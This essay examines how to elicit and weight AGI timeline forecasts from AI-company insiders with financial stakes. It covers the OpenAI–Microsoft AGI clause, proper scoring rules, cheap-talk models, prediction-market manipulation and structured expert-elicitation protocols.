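# Eliciting and weighting AI timeline forecasts from insiders with conflicts of interest

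## Who the insiders are and what they stand to gain or lose

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Governments and investors want to know when it will arrive. The people with the closest view of the technology work for the few companies that build the most capable, or "frontier", models. Current executives and employees of those companies are insiders. Many of them also have a conflict of interest, meaning a financial or other stake in what people believe about when AGI will arrive.

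In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, told *The Wall Street Journal* that he expected AGI within two to three years. Earlier in the year he had said three to five. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, according to Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*. Hassabis has probably seen more of what unreleased AI systems can do than almost anyone outside the leading companies. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview. Weighing his forecast means using whatever he knows while accounting for his stake in it, and the first step is to work out what he actually forecast.

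### What a timeline forecast has to specify

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined milestone. Hassabis's "two to three years" doesn't specify one. He might mean a 50% chance before late 2029 or a 90% chance, and he might put any share of the remaining probability on the 2040s or on never. Suppose two people both answer "about 2029". One gives a 50% chance by 2029 and 95% by 2033. The other gives 50% by 2029 but only 65% by 2045, because she thinks that if current methods stall, the next good idea could take decades. A government planning for 2040 would plan differently depending on which of them it believed.

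Forecasters usually express such beliefs as quantiles. The 10% quantile is the date before which the forecaster puts 10% of the probability, and the 50% quantile is the median. 澎湃新闻 reports that in June 2026 Hassabis gave an estimate of three to five years, with an error of no more than a year. That is a little closer to a quantile forecast, but a margin of error means little without a probability.

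AGI forecasts also need a definition of AGI. Seven weeks before the Hassabis interview, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, qualified as AGI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes him as saying "I think we're there" and reports that OpenAI defines AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. Hassabis's definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and checking whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Brockman and Hassabis may therefore agree on the facts about the models, even though Brockman says AGI has arrived and Hassabis expects it in 2028 or 2029.

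Wording can move the date much further than that. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight definitions of AGI in use, ranging from systems that do most economically valuable work to AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labor. Framing the question differently while keeping the same definition moved the answers by another ten to fifteen years.

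Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists, when companies deploy it widely, and when it visibly changes the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. Insiders' private knowledge bears mostly on the first of these dates, because a new capability will probably exist inside the company that built it before anyone else sees it. I would be surprised if that knowledge helped them nearly as much in predicting how fast hospitals or law firms will change the way they work.

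### Executives, research staff and former insiders

Executives see training results, chip contracts and plans for the next two years across the whole company. Research staff see less but work directly with the models, and someone who runs evaluations may notice that a method has stopped improving well before the chief executive hears of it. Frontier companies are also best placed to measure how much AI already speeds up AI research, which Sarma and colleagues consider the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. But they also note that people in the same organization, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

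Executives and staff may both own shares whose value rises with expectations about AI, and both have salaries and reputations that depend on the company. They differ more in their influence. An executive's remark reaches investors and legislators, while one engineer's answer to an anonymous survey doesn't affect any company's valuation, so the engineer has a conflict of interest but almost no opportunity to profit from misstating a forecast. Insiders can also have stakes that aren't financial. Someone who took the job to bring AGI about, or to make it safe, has based years of work on the belief that it is coming fairly soon.

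Former insiders' knowledge becomes dated after they leave a company, but they may keep their financial stake in it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, left in May 2024. Two years later he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI about his stake in the company, as The American Bazaar reports. Former insiders may also have quarreled with the company's leaders. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site that covered the trial, Sutskever had prepared a report accusing chief executive Sam Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and the board partly relied on it when it fired Altman in November 2023. Sutskever then voted to reinstate him. The date a former insider last had access and their current shareholding are therefore more useful to a reader than their job title.

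### Incentives in both directions

Short timelines help a company raise money, since few investors would fund enormous data centers for a technology expected in 2070. They also help with hiring, because ambitious researchers want to be there when the technology arrives, and they help executives get the attention of governments. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, notes that predictions of imminent AGI help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on hardware and energy. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Kersting sees even the warnings of danger as a bid for control, because if the technology is so dangerous that only the company can operate it, everyone else depends on the company. This establishes a motive, but Kersting does not point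 to any executive who privately believed in a later date than they gave in public.

Insiders can also benefit from forecasting long timelines. A chief executive who announced that the next model would replace most office workers could expect public alarm and a summons from the legislature. Contracts can also reward caution. In 2025, for example, while OpenAI and Microsoft were renegotiating their partnership, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman believed OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach it. Under the existing contract, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's future products once AGI arrived, according to Futurism's summary of that report.

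Both pressures can act on the same person. Hassabis shortened his forecast and argued that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation" in the same interview. A near date may please his investors but also strengthen the case for rules he does not want. We therefore cannot tell which way a forecast leans just from knowing who employs the forecaster, and there would be no basis for applying a fixed correction, such as adding five years to every insider's date.

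### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, some commercial terms in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft depended on whether AGI had arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the wording from 2019, when OpenAI offered to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is hard to apply in a commercial dispute. Under a 2023 agreement, AGI would reportedly count as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

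Until October 2025, OpenAI alone had the power to decide that AGI had arrived, according to Nolan (2025) in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*. It is unclear how that power fitted with the profit test, because the companies had not disclosed the 2023 agreement. OpenAI announced two later revisions, one in October 2025 and one in April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), which changed who decides whether AGI has arrived and what depends on that decision.

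| Period | Who decided | What a finding of AGI would do |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI, with a reported profit test from 2023 | Cut Microsoft off from later technology |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI declares, an independent expert panel verifies | End the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive rights; Microsoft keeps access to models through 2032 |
| From April 2026 | Nobody needs to | Nothing for the revenue share, which runs through 2030 up to a cap; Microsoft's license, now non-exclusive, runs through 2032 |

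Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI by early 2023 and was aiming for a return of $92 billion, according to planning documents from that time described in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports a Microsoft employee's testimony that the company had collected roughly $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship by the time of the 2026 trial. Most of the return Microsoft hoped for was still to come, and an early declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have put it at risk. Nolan writes that Microsoft reportedly feared OpenAI would use a high-performing model as the occasion for such a declaration. That possibility gave OpenAI bargaining power, which grew as AGI looked more plausible.

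The expert panel of October 2025 took the final judgment on AGI away from the party that stood to gain from it. Six months later the companies removed the incentive. The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Directions on Microsoft (2026) reads as the end of the "until AGI" condition. Brockman made his remark about Astra a little over four months after that. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Two years earlier, his remark about Astra could have started a dispute over billions of dollars. He still made it at a product launch, and Siegler considers it marketing, so removing one stake did not remove all of them.

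### Four reasons for a gap

Suppose insiders' median date for a well-defined milestone is 2030 and outsiders' is 2045. This gap could have at least four causes, which need different treatment.

Insiders may misreport strategically, stating forecasts they don't believe because of the effect on others. The remedy is to change their incentives by asking in private, publishing only group results, rewarding accuracy, and requiring them to disclose their holdings. If misreporting were the whole explanation for insiders' early forecasts, they would give later dates in a confidential survey than in interviews.

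Motivated belief is harder to correct. The insider sincerely holds the forecast, partly because it suits his interests, so a promise of anonymity won't change his answer. Asking him to argue against himself may help, for instance by having him describe how the milestone could fail to arrive by 2040 before he gives any number. A record of his earlier forecasts would help more, because an error that is consistently in the same direction can be measured and corrected.

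Selection can produce the gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts even if everyone is honest and clear-headed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies betting on them. Better questions won't fix this, because the bias comes from who answers them. The analyst has to widen the sample to include people who turned down such jobs or have since left them, or find out what insiders believed before they joined. Outsiders select themselves as well. More than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and some of them may be in universities because they think so.

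The insiders may instead know more than outsiders. If so, the gap between their forecasts is useful evidence, and correcting for it would make the combined forecast worse. Outsiders should then move toward 2030, ideally after seeing what the insiders have seen. If the companies won't share that information, the analyst can at least check whether insiders beat outsiders on questions that resolve within months.

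A single case, such as the dispute between Altman and Nadella, can do little to distinguish these explanations. Each man's reported view suited his company's position in the negotiation, so either may have been bargaining, and either may have come to believe what was convenient. Altman, the founder of an AGI company, and Nadella, the head of a large software firm, also reached their jobs by different routes. Altman probably had better information, but his advantage over Nadella was smaller than it would be over an ordinary outsider, because Microsoft had a license to OpenAI's technology and, as Piedmont Exedra reports, the right to place 20 of its own employees at OpenAI.

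### Calibration and scoring

Telling the four apart requires many forecasts with known outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Nobody can check this for AGI, because it will arrive at most once, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of any track record on AGI among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Analysts can check calibration on nearer questions, such as benchmark scores or next year's spending on chips, but skill at those may not carry over to predicting a date decades away.

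A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be candid on such questions. It is a score or payment, settled once the outcome is known, whose expected value is highest when they report what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely but reports 90% will do somewhat better if it happens and much worse if it doesn't, so she expects a lower score from exaggerating. This holds only if she has no other stake in what she reports. An executive in the middle of a funding round is unlikely to move his forecast toward his real belief for a prize of a few hundred dollars. Real-money prediction markets have the same problem. Sarma and colleagues warn that participants with interests in AI companies may manipulate prices to influence the public story, most easily in thinly traded markets on distant events.

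## What theory predicts when a forecaster has a stake in the answer

How much a stake distorts a forecast depends on what the forecaster gains by influencing people and what she loses by being wrong. A few lines of algebra give the size of the distortion for the most widely used scoring rule.

### The Brier score with an outside stake

The Brier score, also called the quadratic score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) turns the score into a reward by subtracting it from 1, and notes that the result is a strictly proper scoring rule.

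To see why it rewards honesty, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p, reports r, and pays a penalty of k dollars times the squared error. Her expected penalty is

k[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²] = k(r − p)² + kp(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on her report, so she does best by making the first term zero, which means reporting r = p.

Now suppose her report also influences other people, and she gains b·r dollars from that influence. Her expected payoff is

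b·r − k(r − p)² − kp(1 − p).

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports r, misreporting adds k(r − p)² to her expected penalty, and the influence she gains from her report is worth br to her. Setting the derivative of her expected payoff, b − 2k(r − p), to zero gives r = p + b/(2k). With k = $500 and b = $100, she overstates the probability by 100/1,000, or 10 percentage points, so if she believes there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2030, she reports 50%. The exaggeration adds $5 to her expected penalty and gains her influence worth $10.

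The shift is the same whatever she believes, so an analyst who knew b and k could subtract 10 points from her report. (This doesn't work if she reports 100%, because she would do so for any belief of 90% or more.) But the analyst rarely knows b, and in AI it may be very large. With k still at $500, a founder who stood to gain $1 million by moving opinion from 0% to 100% would report 100% whatever she believed.

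Raising k would reduce the shift, but limiting it to one percentage point requires a k fifty times as large as b, or $50 million for the founder. Few people would volunteer to risk a penalty that large, so the organizer would have to offer a reward instead, and an honest forecaster who believed the probability was 50% would collect $37.5 million.

Reducing b is much cheaper. If the organizer publishes only the average of fifty forecasts, each forecaster moves the published number by a fiftieth as much, so a b of $100 becomes $2 and the shift falls from 10 points to 0.2. This works even if all fifty have the same stake, as long as they don't coordinate. Anonymity removes the part of b that comes from having one's name on a forecast, such as an investor's memory of what the chief executive predicted, but not the part that comes from the influence of the published average. Both measures still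 need k to be above zero. Otherwise, under the formula, even a tiny stake pushes the report to the limit, and only the forecaster's dislike of lying holds it back. This is one argument for accuracy payments like those in LEAP, a panel survey on AI.

The algebra also treats a dollar as equally valuable to the forecaster whichever way the event turns out. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that the quadratic rule is not proper for someone who dislikes risk. Such a forecaster will report a probability closer to 50% than she believes, because at 50% the payment is the same either way. If the organizer knows her attitude to risk, he can correct for this by adjusting the payments.

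### Deducting the stake from the payment

Many stakes depend on a decision that the forecast will inform. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, uses the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if the chance of rain is above some threshold. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a kickback if the mayor rents it. Say the kickback is $20, the threshold is 50% and k is again $500. Misreporting his belief by d lowers the forecaster's expected score by 500d², so he gains by lying whenever his real belief is less than 20 points below the threshold. If he believes the chance of rain is 35%, he reports just over 50%, but if he believes it is 10%, he tells the truth.

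An AI executive could face the same choice. If a government planned to license frontier models once the estimated chance of AGI by 2030 passed 50%, an executive who opposed licensing and believed the chance was 55% would be tempted to report 49%.

Boutilier's remedy is to pay the expert an ordinary proper score minus whatever he gains from the decision. If the mayor rents the hall, she deducts his $20 kickback, so he cares only about his score. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal in this setting has this form. But the mayor has to know the size of the kickback. If she knows each of the expert's possible gains only to within δ dollars, lying can earn him up to 2δ, or up to δ if she always uses the same point in her range of estimates. Keeping the threshold secret reduces the temptation to lie but does not remove it, because an expert who can guess roughly where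 the threshold is will still lie when his belief is close to it.

An expert can also refuse to take part and hope that the decision goes his way. To prevent this, the decision maker may have to offer him as much as the decision is worth to him. Boutilier concludes that she should look for experts whose interests match hers, whose stakes are small compared with hers, or whom she can require to answer. An engineer with a modest shareholding might have a small enough stake. The government would probably have to require a founder with hundreds of millions of dollars in shares to answer, and it would still need a good estimate of what the decision was worth to him.

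### Talk that costs nothing

Nobody scores an interview, so k is zero, apart from any damage to the speaker's reputation. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model, in which an informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The sender reveals only a range that contains the truth, and the ranges become coarser as the two parties' interests diverge.

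Suppose an insider knows the year in which AGI will arrive, while the listener thinks every date from 2027 to 2047 is equally likely. The listener wants an accurate date, but she knows the insider wants her to believe one that is two years too early. If she took exact dates at face value, he would subtract two years. If she added two years back, he would subtract four, and so on without end, because he faces no penalty for exaggerating. A Brier penalty would increase as he exaggerated more, so he would settle on a fixed amount of exaggeration that the listener could undo.

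The insider can credibly convey only whether the date falls before or after 2041. When he says "before", the listener assumes 2034, the middle of that range, and when he says "after", she assumes 2044. An insider who knows that the date is 2041 would like her to believe 2039, which is five years from both 2034 and 2044, so he has no reason to prefer either message. He prefers "before" if the true date is any earlier and "after" if it is any later, so the message he sends is true.

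If the forecaster wanted to mislead the listener by only one year, he could convey three ranges instead of two. If he wanted to mislead her by five years or more, he could convey nothing, and her best guess would remain 2037, the middle of the period. Under this model, we may learn from Hassabis's "two to three years" only that he puts AGI in the earliest of a few broad ranges. But the model assumes that the listener knows the size and direction of the bias, and no outsider knows either for Hassabis.

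*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) finds that a sender's message can become less informative when the receiver has an independent, unbiased signal of her own. A government that builds its own AI testing team gains what the team learns, but companies won't necessarily give it more precise information.

### Opposed senders and evidence they can show

Consulting more insiders helps only if their biases differ. In Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001), a decision maker hears from two fully informed experts in turn. If both want to push her in the same direction, she never gains by consulting the second. If they want to push her in opposite directions, she always gains, and an extended debate with a chance of rebuttal may reveal the whole truth. So hearing from ten chief executives who all want investors to expect AGI soon may be no more useful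 than hearing from the least biased of them. It would be more useful to pair one of them with an equally well-informed person who would profit from a late date. OpenAI and Microsoft were such a pair while their contract had its AGI clause.

*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini 2002) shows that a decision maker can learn the whole truth from two experts, even very biased ones, if the question has more than one dimension and the experts' biases don't point along the same line. She relies on each expert only for the aspect on which that expert has no reason to mislead her. She might, for example, take one executive's word on how fast capabilities are improving and a rival's on how much computing power the next step needs. This requires both experts to know the truth exactly, and the decision maker to know which way each is biased. AI insiders know different parts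 of the truth, so their honest disagreements would be hard to tell from lies.

Insiders can also show evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. In those models, silence is informative. For example, each company might test its newest model on a scale from 0 to 100 and want to look advanced. If people didn't hold silence against a company, they would assume that it had scored 50, so every company with more than 50 would publish. People would then assume that the silent companies averaged 25, so every company above 25 would publish, and this would continue until only the lowest scorers had a reason to stay silent.

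Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, describe when a decision maker can rely on people with a stake in her decision. If she is skeptical and knows which way a single interested party leans and what sort of evidence it has, she can learn everything from it by assuming the worst about anything it leaves out. A less sophisticated decision maker can still reach the right decision if several informed parties compete and, whenever she is about to go wrong, at least one of them would gain by correcting her. At AI companies, however, outsiders often don't know which tests the staff have run, and a company may keep a result secret because it would help competitors, so silence is much weaker evidence that a result was unfavorable. There is also no way to verify a future date. A company can disclose test results and training costs, but outsiders must still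 work out what these imply about AGI.

### Reputation

Forecasters who have no money at stake may still want to look well informed. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that this desire can pull forecasts in either direction. Suppose observers take a forecaster's prediction at face value and judge her talent by comparing it with the outcome. She will then shade it toward the consensus, because an unusual forecast is more likely to be far off and make her look poorly informed. Once observers expect the shading, forecasts are no longer biased on average but become less precise.

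In a contest with a single prize, forecasters exaggerate their differences. Suppose nineteen people have predicted AGI between 2032 and 2034, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest. If a twentieth forecaster also believes 2033 and says so, she will almost certainly have to beat several others or share the prize with them. If she says 2029, she wins whenever AGI arrives before the middle of 2030.

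Both pressures probably affect AI forecasts. Researchers inside a company may shift their forecasts toward what their colleagues expect, while academics shift theirs toward what other academics expect, which would widen the gap between the two groups even if nobody owned company stock. Public commentators are more like contestants, since people will remember whoever correctly predicted an early date. Accountability also depends on the date predicted. Someone who predicts 2028 will soon face the result, while a senior figure who predicts 2055 may well have retired by then.

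### Markets with interested traders

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues model a market in which Alice trades first and Bob second. Alice also receives a payment from outside the market that rises with the final price. She might be a vaccine maker who will sell more doses if a high price convinces health officials that a bad flu season is coming. In the basic model, Bob knows about this payment.

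Alice and Bob trade in a hypothetical market on AGI by 2030. Alice's private evidence is either strong, making the event 60% likely, or weak, making it 40% likely, and she will gain $190 outside the market if Bob thinks it is strong. Under the logarithmic scoring rule that Chen and colleagues use, with one unit of score worth $1,000, moving the price to 60% on weak evidence would cost her $81 on average. That is less than she would gain, so Bob can't infer from a price of 60% that her evidence is strong. If it is strong, she can convince him by pushing the price to 70%, which costs her $23 on average. With weak evidence the same move would cost $192, more than she would gain. Bob can therefore infer that her evidence is strong, and he corrects her overstatement by trading the price back to 60%.

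This is possible only if strong evidence would make Alice willing to go at least as high as she would with weak evidence. Even then, she can end up trading the same way whatever she knows, and her information is lost. If Bob isn't sure whether Alice has an outside payment, and the payment would be large enough, no trade of hers can reliably reveal her evidence. A conflict of interest that everyone knows about may therefore do less damage than one that traders only suspect. Chen and colleagues add that anonymous manipulators cannot build up credibility with other traders, which is a problem for timeline markets where traders use pseudonyms. Anonymity lowers b in a survey that publishes only an average, but in a market it keeps Bob from knowing whether Alice has an outside payment.

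Hanson and Oprea (2009) are more optimistic in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*. In their model, other traders are unsure what price the manipulator wants, and greater uncertainty about this target can make prices more accurate on average. The manipulator's trades increase the profit from being informed, so more people put effort into becoming informed. Researchers have since used laboratory markets with manipulators to test such ideas. The argument is weaker for AI timelines, because much of the relevant information is inside the companies and outsiders can't obtain it, however much they would profit from it.

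Insiders may also be able to change the outcome, for instance by delaying a product launch. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) studies two people whose votes help decide the event they bet on. If the first trader thinks the second is likely enough to trade too, she sets a price that lets them split the profit, and the price no longer reflects the expected outcome. In one example with the quadratic rule, about a 5% chance that the second will trade is enough.

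Employees with shares could distort prediction market prices without trying to mislead anyone. Chen and colleagues note that a risk-averse trader may use the market as insurance. If an engineer's shares would rise sharply on an early arrival of AGI, she might bet on a late arrival to protect herself, and her trades would make AGI look further off than she believes.

Staff at AI companies have already traded on company information. OpenAI fired an employee who, according to its chief executive of applications, Fidji Simo, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets" (WIRED, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*). OpenAI has not disclosed the trades. Gizmodo reports that the data platform Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the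 video generator Sora. The suspicious timing of these positions doesn't prove that employees placed them.

In May 2026, prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with fraud and money laundering. They allege that he risked about $2.75 million on the prediction market Polymarket and made about $1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The bets were on Google's most-searched people of 2025, not on AI progress (Fortune, 2026). In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that such wagers are not financial instruments under US commodities law and that the United States has no authority over a foreigner betting on a foreign platform (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

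A trader who bets on what he knows moves the price toward the truth, so the conduct alleged against Spagnuolo would have made the market more accurate. Such trading is nearly the opposite of Alice's bluff. The rules against it protect employers and other traders, but they also keep the best-informed people out of markets on AI or push them to trade in secret.

### Questions that resolve too late to pay on

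These payments can be made only after the question resolves. If that happens in 2045, a forecaster who discounts future money at 5% a year values a $500 penalty at about $198 today. Her gain from influence is immediate, so with b = $100 the shift grows from 10 percentage points to 25.

The date of payment can distort a forecast even when the forecaster has no outside stake. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that the Brier score stops being proper when one outcome pays sooner than the other and the forecaster prefers money sooner. AGI questions have this structure, since "Will AGI arrive by 2040?" can resolve as yes in 2030 but as no only in 2040. If the organizer pays on resolution, a forecaster who puts the probability at 50%, expects any yes to come around 2030 and discounts at 5% a year does best by reporting 62%. Paying everyone on the same date removes this distortion,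 but then everyone must wait until 2040.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to pay people before the outcome is known, or without using the outcome at all. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, Prelec (2004) asks respondents for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. Respondents earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that proves more common than people predicted. If 60% of respondents say that AGI will arrive by 2035 and the average prediction was 45% (Prelec uses a geometric average), each person who gave that answer earns the logarithm of 60/45, about 0.29. If the other 40% said no and the average prediction for that answer was 55%, each of them loses about 0.32.

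This method rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who expects AGI by 2035 will usually guess that this view is more common than others realize, so she expects to score best by reporting it. The proof assumes a large sample of people who share prior beliefs and would draw the same conclusions from the same information. It also assumes that they care only about their scores, because an outside stake would add to the payoff, as it does with the Brier score.

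If the respondents share a sincere bias, the truth serum's results will reflect it. Employees who joined a company because they expected AGI soon will honestly say so and earn their points. If the respondents share a motive to exaggerate, the points discourage exaggeration only as long as each person expects the others to be honest.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed peer prediction, which pays each respondent according to how well her report predicts another's. The organizer turns her report into a forecast of the other person's, using a model of how their information is related, and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if the model is right, but it can also be an equilibrium for everyone to give the same answer regardless of what they know. The payments don't penalize a shared bias, because it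 makes reports easier to predict from one another, and a group that wants to exaggerate can agree on an answer and still be paid.

Asking people about their peers can be informative even without such payments. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience in *Futures with Digital Minds*. The survey included predictions of what peers would say about timing. They warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider such systems likely or important. A participant who knew this could predict the others' answers well without knowing anything more about when the systems will arrive.

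Organizers can also reward forecasters for predicting what a panel will conclude later, when it has more information. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) develops a market version where a later forecaster's report stands in for the outcome. The paper derives an upper limit on what a trader can gain by misreporting and calculates how much information the later forecaster needs for that limit to be small.

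The effect of a shared bias depends on who makes the later judgment. An insider who believes 60% but expects a panel of company staff to say 75% will earn most by reporting 75%. If the panel is made up of outsiders who will have seen the companies' test results, she has to predict what those results will convince them of, and a bias she shares only with her colleagues will cost her money.

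## How formal elicitation protocols handle interested experts

If no affordable payment can outweigh a forecaster's stake, the organizer can still decide who words the question, who hears whose answer and who combines the answers into a single forecast. Structured elicitation protocols set rules for all three. Engineers, ecologists and food-safety agencies use them to get probabilities from experts when data are scarce.

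The designers of these protocols worried mostly about honest mistakes, such as overconfidence and anchoring, which means adjusting too little from a starting number. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) discusses such mistakes at length but mentions motivational biases only in one parenthesis, which defines them as biases that "come from deliberate attempts to affect an outcome". This definition leaves out motivated belief, which isn't deliberate. According to the NRC, the most effective remedy for the honest mistakes is to make experts aware of them, which would do little to deter an executive who is exaggerating on purpose.

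### Delphi, SHELF, IDEA and Cooke's interviews

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire separately, a facilitator sends them a summary of everyone's answers, and they answer again, usually for a few rounds. They don't learn who said what, so an engineer can disagree with a famous founder without knowing it. But anonymity hides the founder's stake from people who might want to discount his argument. The facilitator could label each argument with the kind of stake behind it, for example "holds shares in an AI company".

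An expert with a conflict of interest can also skew the summary sent back to the panel. If nine experts say 2040 and an insider says 2028, the average becomes more than a year earlier while the median stays at 2040, so the median is safer to send back. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, note that answers in Delphi studies may converge without becoming more accurate, and that feedback seems to need the experts' reasons as well as their numbers.

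The Sheffield method, also called SHELF after its toolkit, brings the experts together in a workshop. Each expert first writes down a private judgment. The facilitator then shows the judgments to the group, and the experts discuss their differences and try to agree on the distribution that an impartial observer would hold after listening to them. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) includes the method among its three main protocols. According to EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), the method's advocates expect a better-informed result because the experts share and debate what they know.

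An insider has the most influence during the group discussion, especially if he cites test results he isn't allowed to show anyone. The private judgments limit this influence a little, because they record what the group believed before he spoke. If everyone's median then moves eight years toward his, the facilitator can ask which evidence changed their minds. Asking what an impartial observer would believe may also help a sincere insider set his hopes aside, though he can still argue that the observer would agree with him.

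In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), each expert researches the question and makes a private estimate, sees the other estimates, discusses them by email, online or in person, and then makes a second, anonymous estimate. The organizer combines the second estimates, typically with equal weights. Because the second estimate is anonymous and the experts don't have to agree, an employee can defend her company's official timeline in front of her boss and then submit a later date.

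IDEA also fixes the order of the questions. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, describe a four-step format in which experts give, in order, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best estimate, and their confidence that the range contains the truth. An insider therefore has to consider how AGI could come late before giving a best estimate such as 2030. They report that this format reduces overconfidence compared with asking for fixed quantiles.

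In an earlier trial of IDEA, 58 experts answered thirteen questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a particular reef would find. Hemming and colleagues report that discussion and feedback improved the final estimates, but that credentials didn't predict which individuals would be most accurate. This suggests that a senior title at an AI company is weak evidence of forecasting skill. But the reef experts probably had little to gain from any particular answer, so we can't infer from the trial whether discussion corrects for conflicts of interest.

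Roger Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, largely keeps the experts apart. An interviewer questions each of them individually, usually asking for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The experts also answer seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, and their scores on these determine each expert's weight. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes the documents that go with the interview, which include a briefing on how the scoring works and sometimes a consent form on which participants disclose conflicts of interest. Everyone commits to the method of combination beforehand, so a founder can't object to the weights after seeing them.

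Seed questions work better against motivated belief than against strategic misreporting. Someone who sincerely expects too much too soon will probably make the same mistake about next year's benchmark scores, and so get less weight. A founder who misreports strategically can answer the seed questions honestly, because he has no stake in them, and a good score then gives more weight to the forecast he distorts. If the questions touch on his company's unreleased products, he may also score well because he already knows the answers. Hanea and Nane recommend that analysts consult a couple of specialists when writing seed questions and then leave those specialists off the panel.

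All four protocols depend on who is on the panel. Organizers often find experts by asking those they already know to suggest others, and an insider may well suggest colleagues. EFSA advises also asking for "counter-experts", people known to hold opposing views.

### Proponents and evaluators in earthquake studies

In the 1980s, two large studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States and got significantly different results. The NRC, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute responded by sponsoring the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published a procedure in 1997 that is now also called SSHAC. Studies in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan have since followed the procedure.

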